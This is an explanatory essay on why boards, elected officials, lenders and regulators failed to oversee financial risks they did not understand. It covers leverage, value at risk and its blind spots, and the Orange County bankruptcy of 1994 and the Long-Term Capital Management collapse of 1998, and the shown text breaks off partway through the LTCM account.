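# Boards and Regulators Overseeing Financial Risks They Could Not Understand, 1994 to 2026

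## What a board sees of a portfolio's risk

When a large pool of money is invested, one group of people usually chooses the investments and another answers for them. The second group, the overseers, may be a company's board of directors, a county's elected supervisors, a regulator or a legislature. Few overseers could price the contracts in the portfolio, and many have other jobs. They have relied instead on models, specialists and credit ratings (an agency's published grades of how likely a borrower is to repay), and since the 1990s some very large losses have followed. Oversight will be harder still for a legislature whose public fund lets AI systems choose its investments.

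### Who oversees whom

Banks have the most fully described layers of oversight. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, writes common standards for banks. Its guidance *Corporate governance* (2026) sets out three "lines of defence" inside a bank. The business line, which includes the traders and lenders, takes the risks and has to manage them day to day. Risk and compliance staff, who should have no part in earning revenue, measure those risks independently and check them against the bank's rules. Internal auditors check whether everyone else's controls work. The board oversees all three. It approves the strategy, decides how much risk the bank may take and chooses the chief executive. Some countries, including Germany, have a separate supervisory board that monitors the managers but does no managing itself.

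Outside the bank, external auditors examine the accounts, and a regulator examines the bank, including its board. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, propose treating the auditors and the regulator as a fourth line of defence. The legislature oversees the regulator: it sets the regulator's powers in law and can call its officials to explain themselves. A public fund can have far fewer layers of oversight, and its only board may be an elected council.

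Detail is lost at each step up to the board. Controls in the business line work on single transactions, as Arndorfer and Minto describe them, while internal auditors visit periodically and pick the areas that look riskiest. The board sees thousands of positions reduced to a few pages of tables. Summarizing is unavoidable, but even the summaries have become too long for directors to read in full. A survey of 1,676 organizations, described in Law Debenture's *Board reporting*, put the average board pack (the papers that directors receive before a meeting) at 220 pages in 2025, 27% more than in 2019. In finance, packs often exceed a thousand pages, according to ICAEW's *Information overload* (2019). Board Intelligence's *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* puts directors' reading speed at up to 30 pages an hour and their reading time at three to four hours per pack. On those figures, a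 director reads at most 120 pages, about half of an average pack, though the company advises boards on their papers and so has a reason to find them too long.

The people who prepare the summary also have a stake in it. Traders earn bonuses on revenue. Risk staff earn less and may lack the skill to challenge a complicated model. Arndorfer and Minto add that risk staff can come to share the traders' view after working beside them for long enough. Stulz (2008), in *Risk Management Failures*, quotes a group of senior bank regulators who found that management hierarchies had filtered information, so that important data reached the top late or distorted. Direct access to the chief risk officer can help directors get round some of this if they know what to ask. The Basel Committee wants the officer to report directly to the board or its risk committee, and to be able to meet them with no executives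 in the room.

### Borrowed money, contracts and limits

Leverage is total assets divided by the owner's money. A fund that puts in $5 million, borrows $95 million and buys $100 million of bonds has leverage of 20 to 1. A 5% fall in the bonds wipes out the fund's $5 million, while a 1% rise earns 20% on it, before interest on the loan. A leveraged fund can therefore look very well run until prices fall.

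Whether anyone notices a fall in a holding's value depends partly on how the holding is valued in the accounts. Marking to market means valuing it at what it would sell for today instead of what it cost. Under this method, a bond that cost $100 and would now sell for $92 is recorded at $92. A fund that carries the same bond at cost reports no loss until it sells.

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. *Risk Measurement* (Linsmeier and Pearson, 1996) gives the example of a contract under which a US company must pay $15 million and receive £10 million in 91 days. At the exchange and interest rates of May 20, 1996, the contract was worth $327,771 to the company. If the pound had then dropped by one cent, the contract would have lost about $98,000 of that value.

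Swaps are derivatives in which two parties exchange payments, most often a fixed interest rate for a floating one. A fund that pays 5% and receives the floating rate on $100 million gains $1 million a year when the floating rate is 6%, and loses $2 million a year when it is 3%. The parties use the $100 million only to calculate the payments and never exchange it. A fund can therefore use swaps to take on a lot of interest-rate risk while barely changing its total assets, and so its leverage by the simple definition.

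The other party to such a contract is the counterparty, which loses money if its partner cannot pay. If a fund fails while owing a bank $3 million on a swap, the bank loses $3 million minus any collateral, or margin, it holds. The bank might take $2 million at the outset (initial margin) and another $1 million on a day when the fund's side of the swap loses $1 million (variation margin).

These parts can turn a small fall in prices into a large sale. Suppose the bonds of the 20-to-1 fund drop by 2%. The fund now has $98 million of assets and $3 million of its own money, so its leverage has risen from 20 to almost 33 even though it hasn't traded. Its lenders mark the bonds to market and demand more margin. To get back to 20 to 1, the fund must sell $38 million of bonds, more than a third of the portfolio, into a market that is already falling.

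A risk limit is a ceiling on some measure of risk. It should prompt action earlier, because a breach should force the firm to reduce the risk or someone senior to decide what to do. If the board had set the limit at 25 to 1, the fund would have breached it on the day of the fall. The Basel Committee wants banks to settle in advance who is told of a breach, when the board is told, and what discipline follows for excessive risk-taking. It also accepts that a bank may choose to exceed a limit temporarily, provided the risk staff report the exemption to the board and keep monitoring the position. That is reasonable, but it also gives managers an approved way to stay above a limit.

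### Value at risk

A limit on leverage is crude because it treats $100 million of three-month government bills the same as $100 million of shares, though their risks are very different. Value at risk, or VaR, spread instead. Large financial firms began using it in the late 1980s, and the bank J.P. Morgan published its own method in 1994. Two years later, international rules let banks use their own VaR models to set the capital they hold against trading losses. VaR appealed partly because it reduces everything in a portfolio to one number that is, in Linsmeier and Pearson's phrase, "suitable for use in the boardroom".

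VaR depends on a chosen probability and holding period. With a probability of 5% and a period of one day, VaR is the loss that the portfolio should exceed on only 5% of days if its holdings stay the same. Practitioners call this VaR at 95%.

The quickest way to calculate it starts from the assumption that daily changes in value follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with its center at zero. The width of the curve is its standard deviation; about two thirds of days fall within one standard deviation of the center. Only 5% of days fall more than 1.65 standard deviations below it. So:

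VaR = z × standard deviation × portfolio value

Here z is 1.65 for 95%, and the standard deviation is a percentage of the portfolio's value. A $100 million portfolio whose value has a daily standard deviation of 1% has a one-day VaR at 95% of 1.65 × 0.01 × $100 million, or $1.65 million. A year has about 250 trading days, so the owner should expect to lose more than $1.65 million on twelve or thirteen of them. A loss that is exceeded about once a month is far smaller than the worst case.

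VaR depends heavily on the chosen probability and period. At 99%, z is 2.33 and VaR rises to $2.33 million. The usual shortcut for a longer period is to multiply the one-day VaR by the square root of the number of days, which gives $5.2 million for ten days at 95% and $7.4 million for ten days at 99%. All of these figures describe the same portfolio on the same evening, so a director learns almost nothing from "VaR: $1.65 million" without the probability and the period.

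Some firms use historical simulation instead of assuming a bell curve. They take today's portfolio, apply to it the market moves of each of, say, the last 100 days, rank the 100 resulting gains and losses, and find the loss that only five exceed. For the currency contract above, Linsmeier and Pearson got about $90,000 this way and $86,625 from the formula. The figures are close because the contract is simple. Linsmeier and Pearson warn that the formula can be badly wrong over periods of weeks for options, which give the holder a right to buy or sell at a fixed price.

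### What the number leaves out

VaR gives a loss threshold but doesn't show how far beyond it a loss may go. This matters because real markets have far more extreme days than a bell curve implies. Under a bell curve, the average loss on the worst 5% of days in the $100 million example would be about $2.06 million, and a $5 million loss would occur about once in 14,000 years. On October 19, 1987, US share prices fell by about a fifth. Stulz describes a firm with a one-day 99% VaR of $100 million whose losses exceed it once in 100 days, exactly as often as they should, but reach $10 billion on that day. The firm's risk management would look excellent on every standard test that counts breaches.

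Traders have reason to take risks that fall in that gap. Stulz points out that they typically share in their profits but do not pay back losses, so unmonitored risks tend to grow. A hypothetical contract that earns $20,000 on 99 days out of 100 and loses $5 million on the other loses an average of $30,200 a day. Yet it loses money on only 1% of days, so its 95% VaR, calculated from its own results, is zero. A trader whose only limit is on VaR could hold any number of these contracts.

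VaR also depends on the choice of past data, because the standard deviation is usually estimated from recent prices. If the last 100 days were quiet and gave a standard deviation of 0.5% instead of 1%, VaR halves to about $0.8 million although the portfolio has not changed. A manager with a VaR limit of $1.65 million may then double the holdings and stay within it, but will be at twice the limit when markets return to normal. The data also determine how far gains on one holding are expected to offset losses on another. Two unrelated holdings of $50 million, each with a standard deviation of 1%, have a combined VaR of $1.17 million. If they start to fall together, as holdings often do in a crisis, their VaR rises to $1.65 million.

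One-day VaR also assumes that the owner can sell or hedge within a day. If buyers disappear and getting out takes 25 trading days, the square-root rule raises the VaR from $1.65 million to $8.25 million. Even that figure assumes that the owner's selling does not push the price down, which it very likely will if the owner is a leveraged fund facing margin calls.

The usual supplement is a stress test, which estimates what the portfolio would lose in a specified disaster, such as a three-percentage-point jump in interest rates. The Basel Committee wants boards to review the results and risk staff to explain the assumptions and weaknesses of their models. Stulz thinks financial firms should run scenarios for any credible crisis, however improbable it seems. But he sees that they might not, because the risk of a disaster with no precedent in the data is a matter of opinion, which leaves more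 to argue about than a statistical model that everyone accepts. A property expert can easily dismiss a risk manager's opinion about house prices, and the outcome then depends on office politics.

In 1996, Linsmeier and Pearson expected traders and front-line risk managers to look at many other measures of the same positions besides VaR. They thought that only senior overseers might use VaR alone, and that even they would often have other information.

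### Four failures of oversight

A large loss does not prove that anyone failed. Stulz imagines an investment with a 99% chance of gaining 25% in a year and a 1% chance of losing 70%. The average return is 24.05%, and well-informed people could reasonably accept it. If the 70% loss then happens, the loss alone does not show whether its probability was 1% or 25%. At 25%, the average return would have been only 1.25%. To judge the decision, an investigator has to establish what the people in charge knew at the time and what they could have learned.

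Looked at that way, oversight can fail in four ways:

- Nobody told the overseer. The facts existed somewhere below and never came up, or came up too late to use.
- The overseer heard about the risk but could not judge it. The position was in the papers, perhaps in full, and no one at the table understood what it could cost.
- The overseer saw a misleading measure. A VaR figure, a credit rating or a value at cost looked safe when the portfolio was not.
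- The overseer knew and did not act. The warning was clear enough, and the limit stayed broken or the question went unasked.

Stulz has his own list of six failures, written from the risk manager's side: staff can measure risks wrongly, overlook them, fail to communicate them, fail to monitor them, fail to manage them, or use the wrong measures for the purpose. He doesn't include a board's failure to act on a danger it understands, because he leaves the decision to take a known risk to the board and top management.

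A remedy for one of the four failures may do nothing for another. Expert directors can't help if nobody reports the risks to them, and a better risk model doesn't help a board that ignores the one it has. Each case from 1994 onward involves at least one of the four failures. Some involve several, since a board can rely on a misleading measure for years and then fail to act on a clear warning.

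## Orange County, 1994: elected supervisors and a leveraged public fund

Orange County, California, filed for bankruptcy on December 6, 1994. Its treasurer, Robert Citron, had borrowed heavily to bet public money on interest rates staying low, but rates had risen all year. The county's investment pool lost between $1.6 billion and $1.7 billion, the largest loss any local government investment pool had recorded.

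Most of the money belonged to cities, school districts and other local bodies. In his *Annual 1992-93 Financial Statement* (1993), Citron reported managing money for 187 public agencies, with 17% of it under the county's own board of supervisors. State law generally required the school districts to deposit their money with the county. By the end of November 1994 the agencies had about $7.6 billion on deposit, and Citron had borrowed against it to hold $20.6 billion of investments.

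The board had five elected members, who also passed the county's budget. In 1985 they delegated the investing to Citron, whom the voters elected separately. They kept the duty to supervise him, and state law required him to send them a monthly report of his transactions. Citron was not much of a specialist himself. In his *Statement of Robert L. Citron* (1995) to a state senate committee, he said he had been an inexperienced investor when he took the job in 1973 and had never owned a share of stock. He relied on market professionals, above all at Merrill Lynch, the brokerage that sold the county most of its securities.

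### How the pool earned its yield

A reverse repurchase agreement is in effect a short-term loan against a bond. The county sold a bond to a broker for cash and promised to buy it back a few months later, with interest. It used the cash to buy a second bond, then borrowed against that one too.

The California State Auditor's *Orange County* (1995) gives a simplified example. The county buys a $1 million Treasury security that pays 6% and borrows $980,000 against it at 5%. It uses the loan to buy a corporate bond that pays 7%, borrows $960,000 against the bond, and buys a third security that pays 7.5%. It then holds $2.94 million of securities on $1 million of its own money. The securities pay $200,600 a year and the loans cost $97,000, so the county earns 10.4% on its million. But the loans run for only 180 days, while the securities run for two and a half to five years. If the county has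 to renew the loans at 8%, its return drops to 4.5%. The securities will also have fallen in price by then, and the broker will want more collateral.

Citron also bought inverse floaters, notes that pay less interest when market rates rise. One might pay 9% minus LIBOR, the rate at which large banks lent to one another in London, so its interest would fall from 6% to 4% if LIBOR rose from 3% to 5%. Because its payments fall while new investments pay more, its price falls further than that of a fixed-rate bond of the same maturity. Fortune's *The culprits of Orange County* (2012) explains that issuers designed such notes to suit particular buyers' opinions, offering higher returns to those who would take the extra risk. The issuers were mostly government-sponsored agencies and large companies, and were unlikely to default.

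Both techniques paid well while rates were low. The portfolio grew from $5.1 billion in January 1991 to $20.9 billion three years later, and leverage reached 2.9 to 1 in October 1993. In January 1994, Citron had about $100 million supporting $2.9 billion of investments in a separate account for the county's general fund, a ratio of 29 to 1.

### What a rise in rates would cost

Bond investors measure this risk by duration, which is roughly the percentage that a holding loses when interest rates rise by one percentage point. The State Auditor's consultants put the pool's duration at 7.4 in November 1994, measured against the deposits. Leverage of 2.7 accounts for much of that: the securities themselves had a duration of about 2.7. Jorion (2004), in *Philippe Jorion's Orange County Case*, a teaching case by a finance professor, puts the rise in rates during 1994 at about three points. So:

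Loss = leverage × duration × rise in rates = 2.7 × 2.7 × 3% ≈ 22% of deposits

That is a loss of about $1.7 billion on $7.6 billion. The consultants used the actual changes in rates and calculated a loss of $1.68 billion. The State Auditor put the actual loss at $1.69 billion. Comparable funds had a duration of 1.8 and would have lost about 5%.

Merrill Lynch had worked out most of this two years earlier. In October 1992 it wrote to Citron that his portfolio, with an average maturity of only 1.4 years, should have had a duration of about one year but had a duration of about seven (Merrill Lynch, 1992). At that duration, a three-point rise in interest rates would have cut the portfolio's value by about 21%. The firm suggested that the county adopt duration as an additional guideline. Citron did not adopt it in any way that reduced the risk, and the consultants put the duration at 8.6 in June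 1994.

The supervisors received a loss estimate in dollars in May 1994 and did nothing with it, so a published value at risk might not have changed what they did. Jorion thinks it could well have prevented the disaster, because investors would have seen the possible loss in dollars, and that may be true of some depositors.

### What the supervisors received

Citron was open with the board about his method. In his August 1991 report he described borrowing three times over on a single original investment, and boasted that "we have perfected the reverse repo procedure to a new level." In September 1993 he told the supervisors that he used leverage of about 2 to 1 and that the strategy depended on interest rates staying low for three years. He added that in his opinion there was no risk of losing principal. In April 1993 Merrill Lynch had sent him bullet points for his next report to the board,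 including the 2-to-1 figure (Merrill Lynch, 1993).

Some of what Citron reported was wrong. The fund's leverage was 2.9 to 1 a month later. He also told the board that he had bought no structured notes for six months, but in that time he had bought over $340 million of inverse floaters, which are a type of structured note.

Citron valued the securities at cost, as accounting standards for municipal pools allowed. By September 1994 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had raised its main rate from 3% to 4.75%. In his *Annual 1993-94 Summary Financial Statement* (1994), Citron told the supervisors that the resulting losses were only "paper" losses, which he did not have to record and would never suffer if he held the securities until they matured. He could hold them that long only if his lenders kept renewing their loans. Valuing at cost also let his office move losses from the county's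 own account to the common pool unseen. Between September and November 1994 it transferred 54 securities to the pool at a book value of $3.2 billion. The State Auditor's consultants put the securities' market value at $2.9 billion, so the other depositors took on a share of $271 million in losses.

Citron had stopped sending the monthly transaction reports in 1991. The board never made him resume them.

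Two internal audits might have prompted questions. The first, which the Los Angeles Times' *County Was Told in ’93 of Treasurer’s Risky Strategies* (1994) dates to 1986, criticized an investment system that Citron alone designed and carried out. The second covered 1991 but did not go out until August 1993. The county's auditors reported that he held $125 million of notes rated around BB when the law required A, and had put as much as 44.6% of surplus money into a class of notes that the law capped at 30%. Citron told them he had broken the rules deliberately to raise returns. The Orange County Auditor-Controller's *Independent Auditor’s Report* (1993) is addressed to the board but marked "not for board agenda," and three supervisors later said they could not remember receiving it. The head of internal audit doubted that more audits would have helped, since his staff checked controls and did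 not assess the portfolio. He was probably right about the interest-rate bet, which was mostly legal. Still, Citron's admission that he had broken the law to raise returns was reason to check his opinion about the risk to principal.

On May 31, 1994, John Moorlach, an accountant running against Citron for treasurer, sent the board's chairman, Thomas Riley, a seven-page letter assessing the portfolio, with copies to the other four supervisors (Moorlach, 1994). He called the pool a bet on falling interest rates in a market where rates were rising. He reported over $300 million of collateral calls, estimated that the pool was already down by as much as $1.2 billion, and calculated that its income would fall to zero if borrowing costs reached 7.7%. He wanted the county to mark the pool to market.

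The board then approved about $1.3 billion of new borrowing in six offerings that July, August and September. The county raised $600 million of it solely to invest in the pool at a profit.

### The duty that the SEC found

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, investigated how the supervisors had approved those offerings. According to its *Report of Investigation in the Matter of County of Orange, California* (1996), an agenda could have 100 or more items, and staff briefed the supervisors on it for an hour or two each week. All six offerings were on the consent calendar, which held the great majority of items. No supervisor recalled reading any of the draft documents for investors.

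The supervisors testified that they had not understood the investment strategy or the danger to the pool's principal. The SEC did not fault them for that, but looked at the budget, which they did understand. Interest from the pool had grown from 7.4% of the county's discretionary budget in 1991–92 to a planned 35% in 1994–95, while the share from property taxes had halved. In August 1994 the county's auditor wrote, in a report copied to the supervisors, that "we should be concerned" about this reliance on interest. The offering documents did not disclose it.

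The SEC reasoned from this that officials who authorize a sale of securities may not approve disclosure they know to be false, or approve it while recklessly disregarding facts that suggest it may mislead. If they know something that casts doubt on the issuer's ability to repay, they must take steps to ensure that investors are told. Those steps could have included reading the documents and questioning staff and advisers. The supervisors did neither, and the SEC concluded that they had not met their obligations.

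The supervisors owed this duty to the people who bought the county's notes. The SEC did not address what they owed the school districts whose money was in the pool. The duty also does not require an elected official to understand an inverse floater. The report was not a judgment, and the supervisors consented to it without admitting or denying anything.

### Why the returns convinced people and the warning did not

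In April 1994 Riley praised Citron's results to the Los Angeles Times, saying, "I don't know how in the hell he does it." The pool yielded 7.74% in the year to June 1994, while the state's pool yielded 4.39%. Citron cited his long record as evidence that his decisions were usually right.

His own report contained most of the real explanation. Borrowing had added two percentage points of yield, well over half of the 3.35-point gap with the state. His securities also had an average maturity of 834 days, against 392 for the state's, and inverse floaters paid extra. Skill could therefore explain little of the gap. The borrowing brought in an extra $251 million that year, so the eventual loss equaled almost seven years of such gains. A few good years were poor evidence of skill because the event that would make the bet lose had not yet happened. Boyle (2000), in *Derivatives, Risk Management and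 Financial Disasters*, uses Orange County and two later cases to argue that traditional performance measures work poorly.

The supervisors also needed the income. With property taxes falling, a safer pool would have meant cutting services or finding other money, so any supervisor who questioned Citron risked creating a budget shortfall.

Moorlach was running for Citron's job when he gave his warning. He was an official of the county Republican committee, and Citron was a Democrat. Citron called the challenge party revenge for his help in an earlier Democratic victory, as the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported, and later said he had thought the criticism was politically motivated. But party loyalty doesn't explain everything, since Riley was a Republican and kept supporting Citron. A Republican state senator withdrew her endorsement of Moorlach that April because she worried that his attacks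 could hurt the county, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Portfolio Critic Declines to Crow 'I Told You So'*. Her worry was reasonable, because if depositors believed Moorlach and withdrew their money at full value, the pool would have to sell securities at a loss, and the agencies that stayed would bear it.

The experts mostly sided with Citron. In April, a director at the rating agency Standard & Poor's said publicly that, after what she described as exceptional scrutiny, the pool's reverse repurchase agreements did not cause anyone there "any concern". Merrill Lynch's chief investment strategist told Citron that higher rates would not last. Moorlach replied, correctly, that Standard & Poor's was rating the county's notes and not the pool, and that Merrill Lynch was selling the pool its derivatives. Voters had no easy way to judge between them. The portfolio was reported at cost, so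 Moorlach had no published loss to point to. Citron won by about 3 to 2.

A market valuation would have done much to settle the argument, and it was not hard to get. On November 3, 1994, the county hired a consulting firm to examine the portfolio. Within a week, Jorion writes, the firm warned that the pool had already suffered a huge loss.

### Whether the county had to go bankrupt

By late November, collateral calls had used up most of the pool's cash. Citron told brokers on November 30 that the pool had "a liquidity problem," according to a transcript in the Los Angeles Times' *What He Said* (1995). The county announced the loss the next day and filed for bankruptcy five days later, after several investment banks declined to renew $1.2 billion of loans. It then sold nearly all of the pool's investments.

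The economist and Nobel laureate Merton Miller thought that declaring bankruptcy and selling the portfolio was a costly mistake. In *The Orange County Bankruptcy and Its Aftermath* (1996), written with the consulting firm Lexecon, he valued the securities at $18.9 billion on December 1, 1994, against $13 billion owed to lenders. The pool had over $640 million in cash and similar holdings, and was earning about $94 million a month while paying $62 million in interest. A lender that refused to renew its loan could sell the bond it held as collateral, which was normally worth more than the loan. Miller concluded that the pool could pay its debts as they fell due, and that the county had chosen bankruptcy. Interest rates then fell, and he estimated that the original portfolio would have gained about $1.8 billion by March 1996, more than the county lost by selling.

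Merrill Lynch had commissioned the study, and it later paid the county $437 million to settle a lawsuit over the losses. The study's figures still need to be addressed, and there are two objections to the case for keeping the investments. First, Miller treated the deposits as the owners' capital, whereas the schools and cities expected their $7.6 billion back in full and the pool had only about $6 billion for them. Second, keeping the investments meant making the same bet with more leverage. At market prices leverage had risen to 3.2 to 1, and the State Auditor's consultants calculated that another one-point rise in interest rates would cost a further $560 million. Jorion points out that many people feared the Federal Reserve would raise rates again at its December 20 meeting, and that very few expected rates to fall as fast as they did in 1995. Miller makes a good case that the pool could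 have paid its lenders for a while, but it is much less clear that supervisors who had not understood the bet should have kept it going.

### The four failures, and the remedies

All four failures of oversight occurred in Orange County. The supervisors did not get the monthly reports, could not judge the strategy that Citron described, were misled about the result because investments were valued at cost, and did not act. The failure to act seems the most serious, because acting would have taken little expertise. They could have enforced the reporting law, or paid for a valuation when Moorlach's letter arrived.

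The SEC ordered the county and its board not to break the antifraud rules again. It imposed no fines, partly because the bankrupt county would have paid them to the US Treasury rather than to investors. The State Auditor recommended written investment policies, a 20% ceiling on reverse repurchase agreements, restrictions on derivatives, reports at least every quarter and a ban on borrowing to speculate. It also recommended that Orange County set up an advisory committee independent of the treasurer.

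California's Government Code now bars local agencies from buying inverse floaters and limits reverse repurchase agreements to 20% of a portfolio's base value, which caps leverage from those agreements at about 1.2. With that cap alone, Citron's securities would still have lost about 10% of deposits in 1994, or $750 million. The code also provides for county oversight committees and quarterly reports, but both are now optional. This is a weakness, since Citron ignored even a compulsory reporting rule for three years without consequence.

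In a separate review, the California State Auditor found that some treasurers in other counties were also taking more risk than suited a short-term public pool. Orange County's board appointed Moorlach treasurer in March 1995. About ten years after the bankruptcy, the Los Angeles Times' *Treasurer's Credo* reported that he published every investment and account balance each month. An analyst at the rating agency Moody's called that openness unusual, which suggests that many other treasurers published less.

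## Long-Term Capital Management, 1998: lenders and regulators who trusted the experts

Unlike Orange County's treasurer, the partners of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) were leading experts in finance. LTCM was a hedge fund, a private investment pool for institutions and wealthy people that can borrow and bet with few legal restrictions. John Meriwether, who had run a very profitable bond-trading group at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, started it in Connecticut in 1994. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options, and David Mullins, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve.

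No regulator limited how much a hedge fund could borrow. The law left that to the banks and brokers that lent to the fund and traded with it. In practice, these firms oversaw LTCM, and the bank and securities regulators oversaw the firms. By late September 1998, LTCM had lost almost 90% of its capital, and 14 of these firms took it over to stop it from defaulting.

### A bet on two nearly identical bonds

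Investors pay slightly more for the US government's newest 30-year bond than for one issued six months earlier, because the newest is the easiest to resell. The two bonds make almost the same payments, and the premium should fade once the government issues another. *How Salesmanship and Brainpower Failed to Save Long-Term Capital* (Siconolfi, Raghavan and Pacelle, 1998) describes how LTCM traded on this price gap in 1994. It bought $2 billion of the older, cheaper bonds and sold short $2 billion of the newer ones, meaning it borrowed and sold them and had to buy them back later. If interest rates rose, the gain on the bonds it had sold short would roughly offset the loss on the bonds it owned, so LTCM only needed the two prices to move closer together. They did, and after six months it took a profit of $25 million.

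That is just 1.25% of $2 billion. In the 1990s, the yields on such bonds seldom differed by much more than a tenth of a percentage point, according to MacKenzie's *Arbitrage*, a 2006 book chapter based largely on interviews with LTCM's partners and rivals. But LTCM had put only $12 million of its own capital into the trade and borrowed the rest against the bonds, so it roughly tripled its money. It would have lost the whole $12 million if the price gap had widened by 0.6%. LTCM could then have put in more capital and waited, since such a trade has to pay off if held until the bonds mature. Robert Citron had defended his bonds in Orange County in much the same way, but both he and LTCM could wait only as long as their lenders allowed.

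Most of the fund's trades used less leverage than that, though still a lot. MacKenzie gives the example of a $5 billion position in swaps and government bonds that needed $100 million to $125 million of capital. It earned $35 million, or 0.7% of the position and around 30% of the capital.

LTCM made similar bets on mortgages, share options and pairs of related shares in North America, Europe and Asia. The official account is *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator. The Working Group found that at the end of 1997 LTCM had $4.8 billion of its own capital and $129 billion of assets. It put leverage at 28 to 1 (the rounded figures give 27). LTCM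 also had privately negotiated derivatives with a face value of $1.3 trillion, most of which would never change hands.

Much of this leverage was new, because LTCM had just returned $2.7 billion to investors without reducing its positions. With that money, the ratio would have been about 17 to 1 instead of 28 to 1. But the five largest US investment banks averaged 27 to 1 a year later, so the ratio alone would not have alarmed anyone used to reading their accounts.

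### A loss of twelve standard deviations

The partners believed they were being careful. MacKenzie reports that their risk model put the standard deviation of the fund's value at 14.5% a year, above the actual figure of 11% until then but below the 20% investors had been told to expect. The estimate depended heavily on correlation, a measure that is 0 for unrelated holdings and 1 for holdings that move in lockstep. The correlations among LTCM's trades had been 0.1 or less over the previous five years, but the partners used about 0.3 in their analyses to be safe.

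By the square-root rule, with 250 trading days in a year:

Daily standard deviation = 14.5% ÷ √250 ≈ 0.92% of capital

0.92% × $4.8 billion ≈ $44 million

On Friday, August 21, 1998, four days after Russia defaulted on part of its debt, LTCM lost about $550 million. A bet on a telecommunications merger lost $150 million before noon, and trades tied to US and British bonds lost about $100 million each. The day's loss was 12.5 times the estimated daily standard deviation. If daily returns followed a bell curve, a loss that large would occur about once in a billion trillion trillion years. Over the whole of August, LTCM lost 44% of its capital, more than ten times the monthly standard deviation of 4.2%.

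LTCM's correlation assumptions were wrong, since correlations jumped to about 0.7 during the crisis, but that can't explain the whole $550 million loss. If LTCM's thirteen major positions had been equally risky, raising every correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 would have increased the daily standard deviation by 43%, from $44 million to about $63 million. The loss was still almost nine times that. Individual prices must also have moved much further than the model allowed. For example, LTCM assumed a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points a year for the US swap spread, the gap between the fixed rate on swaps and the yield on government bonds. The average spread rose by 0.23 percentage points between early summer and September.

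Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, concludes that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on short-term history and concentrated its bets. MacKenzie is less critical of the partners, noting that they raised the historical figures because they did not fully trust them, and that they tested the portfolio against a stock market crash, an Italian default and the failure of Europe's planned currency union. Both accounts can be true, because even with a safety margin, the estimates were still based on five mostly quiet years. The partners had even told investors in sales meetings that a sudden rush into the safest securities could ruin their trades, but they badly misjudged how large it would be.

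### Why unrelated trades failed together

Shell's share price and Japanese interest rates have almost no economic connection, but MacKenzie argues that they moved together because the same traders had positions in both. LTCM's profits had attracted imitators at banks and other hedge funds, and by 1998 many of them owned overlapping parts of its portfolio. In July, Salomon's new owner closed the bank's US arbitrage desk and sold its positions quickly, and everyone with similar trades lost money. Then Russia defaulted on its rouble debt, which few had expected because a government can print its own currency. Traders who had lost money in Russia sold other holdings to meet demands for collateral, and their sales moved prices against others who held the same positions. Some banks' traders hit their value-at-risk limits and had to sell too, so limits meant to protect each bank may have made the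 fall in prices worse.

Frightened investors did prefer safe assets everywhere, but that doesn't explain all the price changes. In MacKenzie's comparison, the volatility implied by the prices of long-dated share index options rose by 7 to 9.5 percentage points in the five markets where LTCM had sold them, and by 4.7 points in Japan, where it had not. Swap spreads rose by 0.40 points in Britain, where LTCM had bet on a fall, and by 0.06 points in France, where it had bet on a rise. These differences are good evidence for the theory of copied trades, although the prices come from the firm that Meriwether ran next, and he might well prefer an explanation that blames imitators.

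LTCM's size also hurt it. A few of its futures positions exceeded 10% of all the contracts outstanding, so it could not sell much without lowering the price of what it still held. By the end of August it had $2.3 billion of capital supporting more than $125 billion of assets, a leverage of about 54 to 1. On September 2, Meriwether faxed his investors a letter reporting the August loss, and within minutes it was on the internet. LTCM owned some hurricane bonds, which pass insurers' storm risks to investors. The price of these bonds dropped 20% that day, although hurricanes had not become more likely.

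Some banks then had a reason to overvalue the options they had bought from LTCM. A higher valuation let a bank demand more collateral, and the banks wanted as much as possible before LTCM failed. With almost no trading in the market, nobody could prove a valuation wrong. Unfavorable valuations of these options cost LTCM around $1 billion, nearly half of its September losses.

### What the lenders knew

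About 75 firms lent to LTCM against securities, and about 50 traded derivatives with it. LTCM often placed the two halves of a trade with different banks, so that neither could see the whole position. Sanford Weill, co-chairman of Citigroup, told Siconolfi and colleagues that the fund "never wanted to discuss what the whole picture was." The chairman of Merrill Lynch, which had raised over $1.5 billion for LTCM, said the firm also saw only the part of the portfolio it dealt with.

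Lenders were reassured by their collateral. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a review by Congress's audit office, notes that the fund had negotiated terms that included zero initial margin. It still paid variation margin, which covered what it already owed. But if LTCM had defaulted, each bank would have had to replace its contracts at whatever they cost by then. If the replacement cost of a swap had risen by $20 million since the last margin payment, a bank with no initial margin would have lost that amount. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest counterparties could lose $3 billion to $5 billion in total.

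The Working Group found that, by most accounts, lenders and investors had given the fund's risks minimal scrutiny. Regulators told GAO that the partners had a "halo" effect, so firms looked at their credentials instead of doing a normal credit analysis. Those credentials, which included a Nobel prize, were decent evidence that the partners understood options, but lenders could not tell from them how much the fund had borrowed.

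Some people refused to deal with LTCM or advised against it. Credit staff at the Union Bank of Switzerland recommended refusing the fund in 1994 because it had a short record and was borrowing heavily elsewhere, but executives kept pressing until they got approval. After a merger, the bank reported losses of $680 million from its dealings with LTCM. At an investment arm of the insurer Conseco, the head of derivatives doubted that markets contained so many mispriced bonds. Scholes told him that LTCM would make money as long as there were people like him, and the company did not invest. LTCM's own officials said that other firms refused to do business with the fund because they thought it would not tell them enough. The skeptics asked ordinary questions that didn't require a better model than LTCM's, and they did not accept a famous name as an answer.

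The other firms' leniency is harder to understand given how little they earned from LTCM compared with what they could lose. Merrill Lynch and Bear Stearns, the broker that processed most of LTCM's trades, each earned only about $25 million a year from the fund. Some of the firms that later rescued it expected to lose $300 million to $500 million each if it defaulted, or at least twelve years of such revenue. But the loss was still hypothetical while the firms were collecting revenue every year. A few executives had also invested their own money in the fund, including $13 million from Bear Stearns's chief executive and $10 million from PaineWebber's chairman. This probably made their staff less willing to ask awkward questions.

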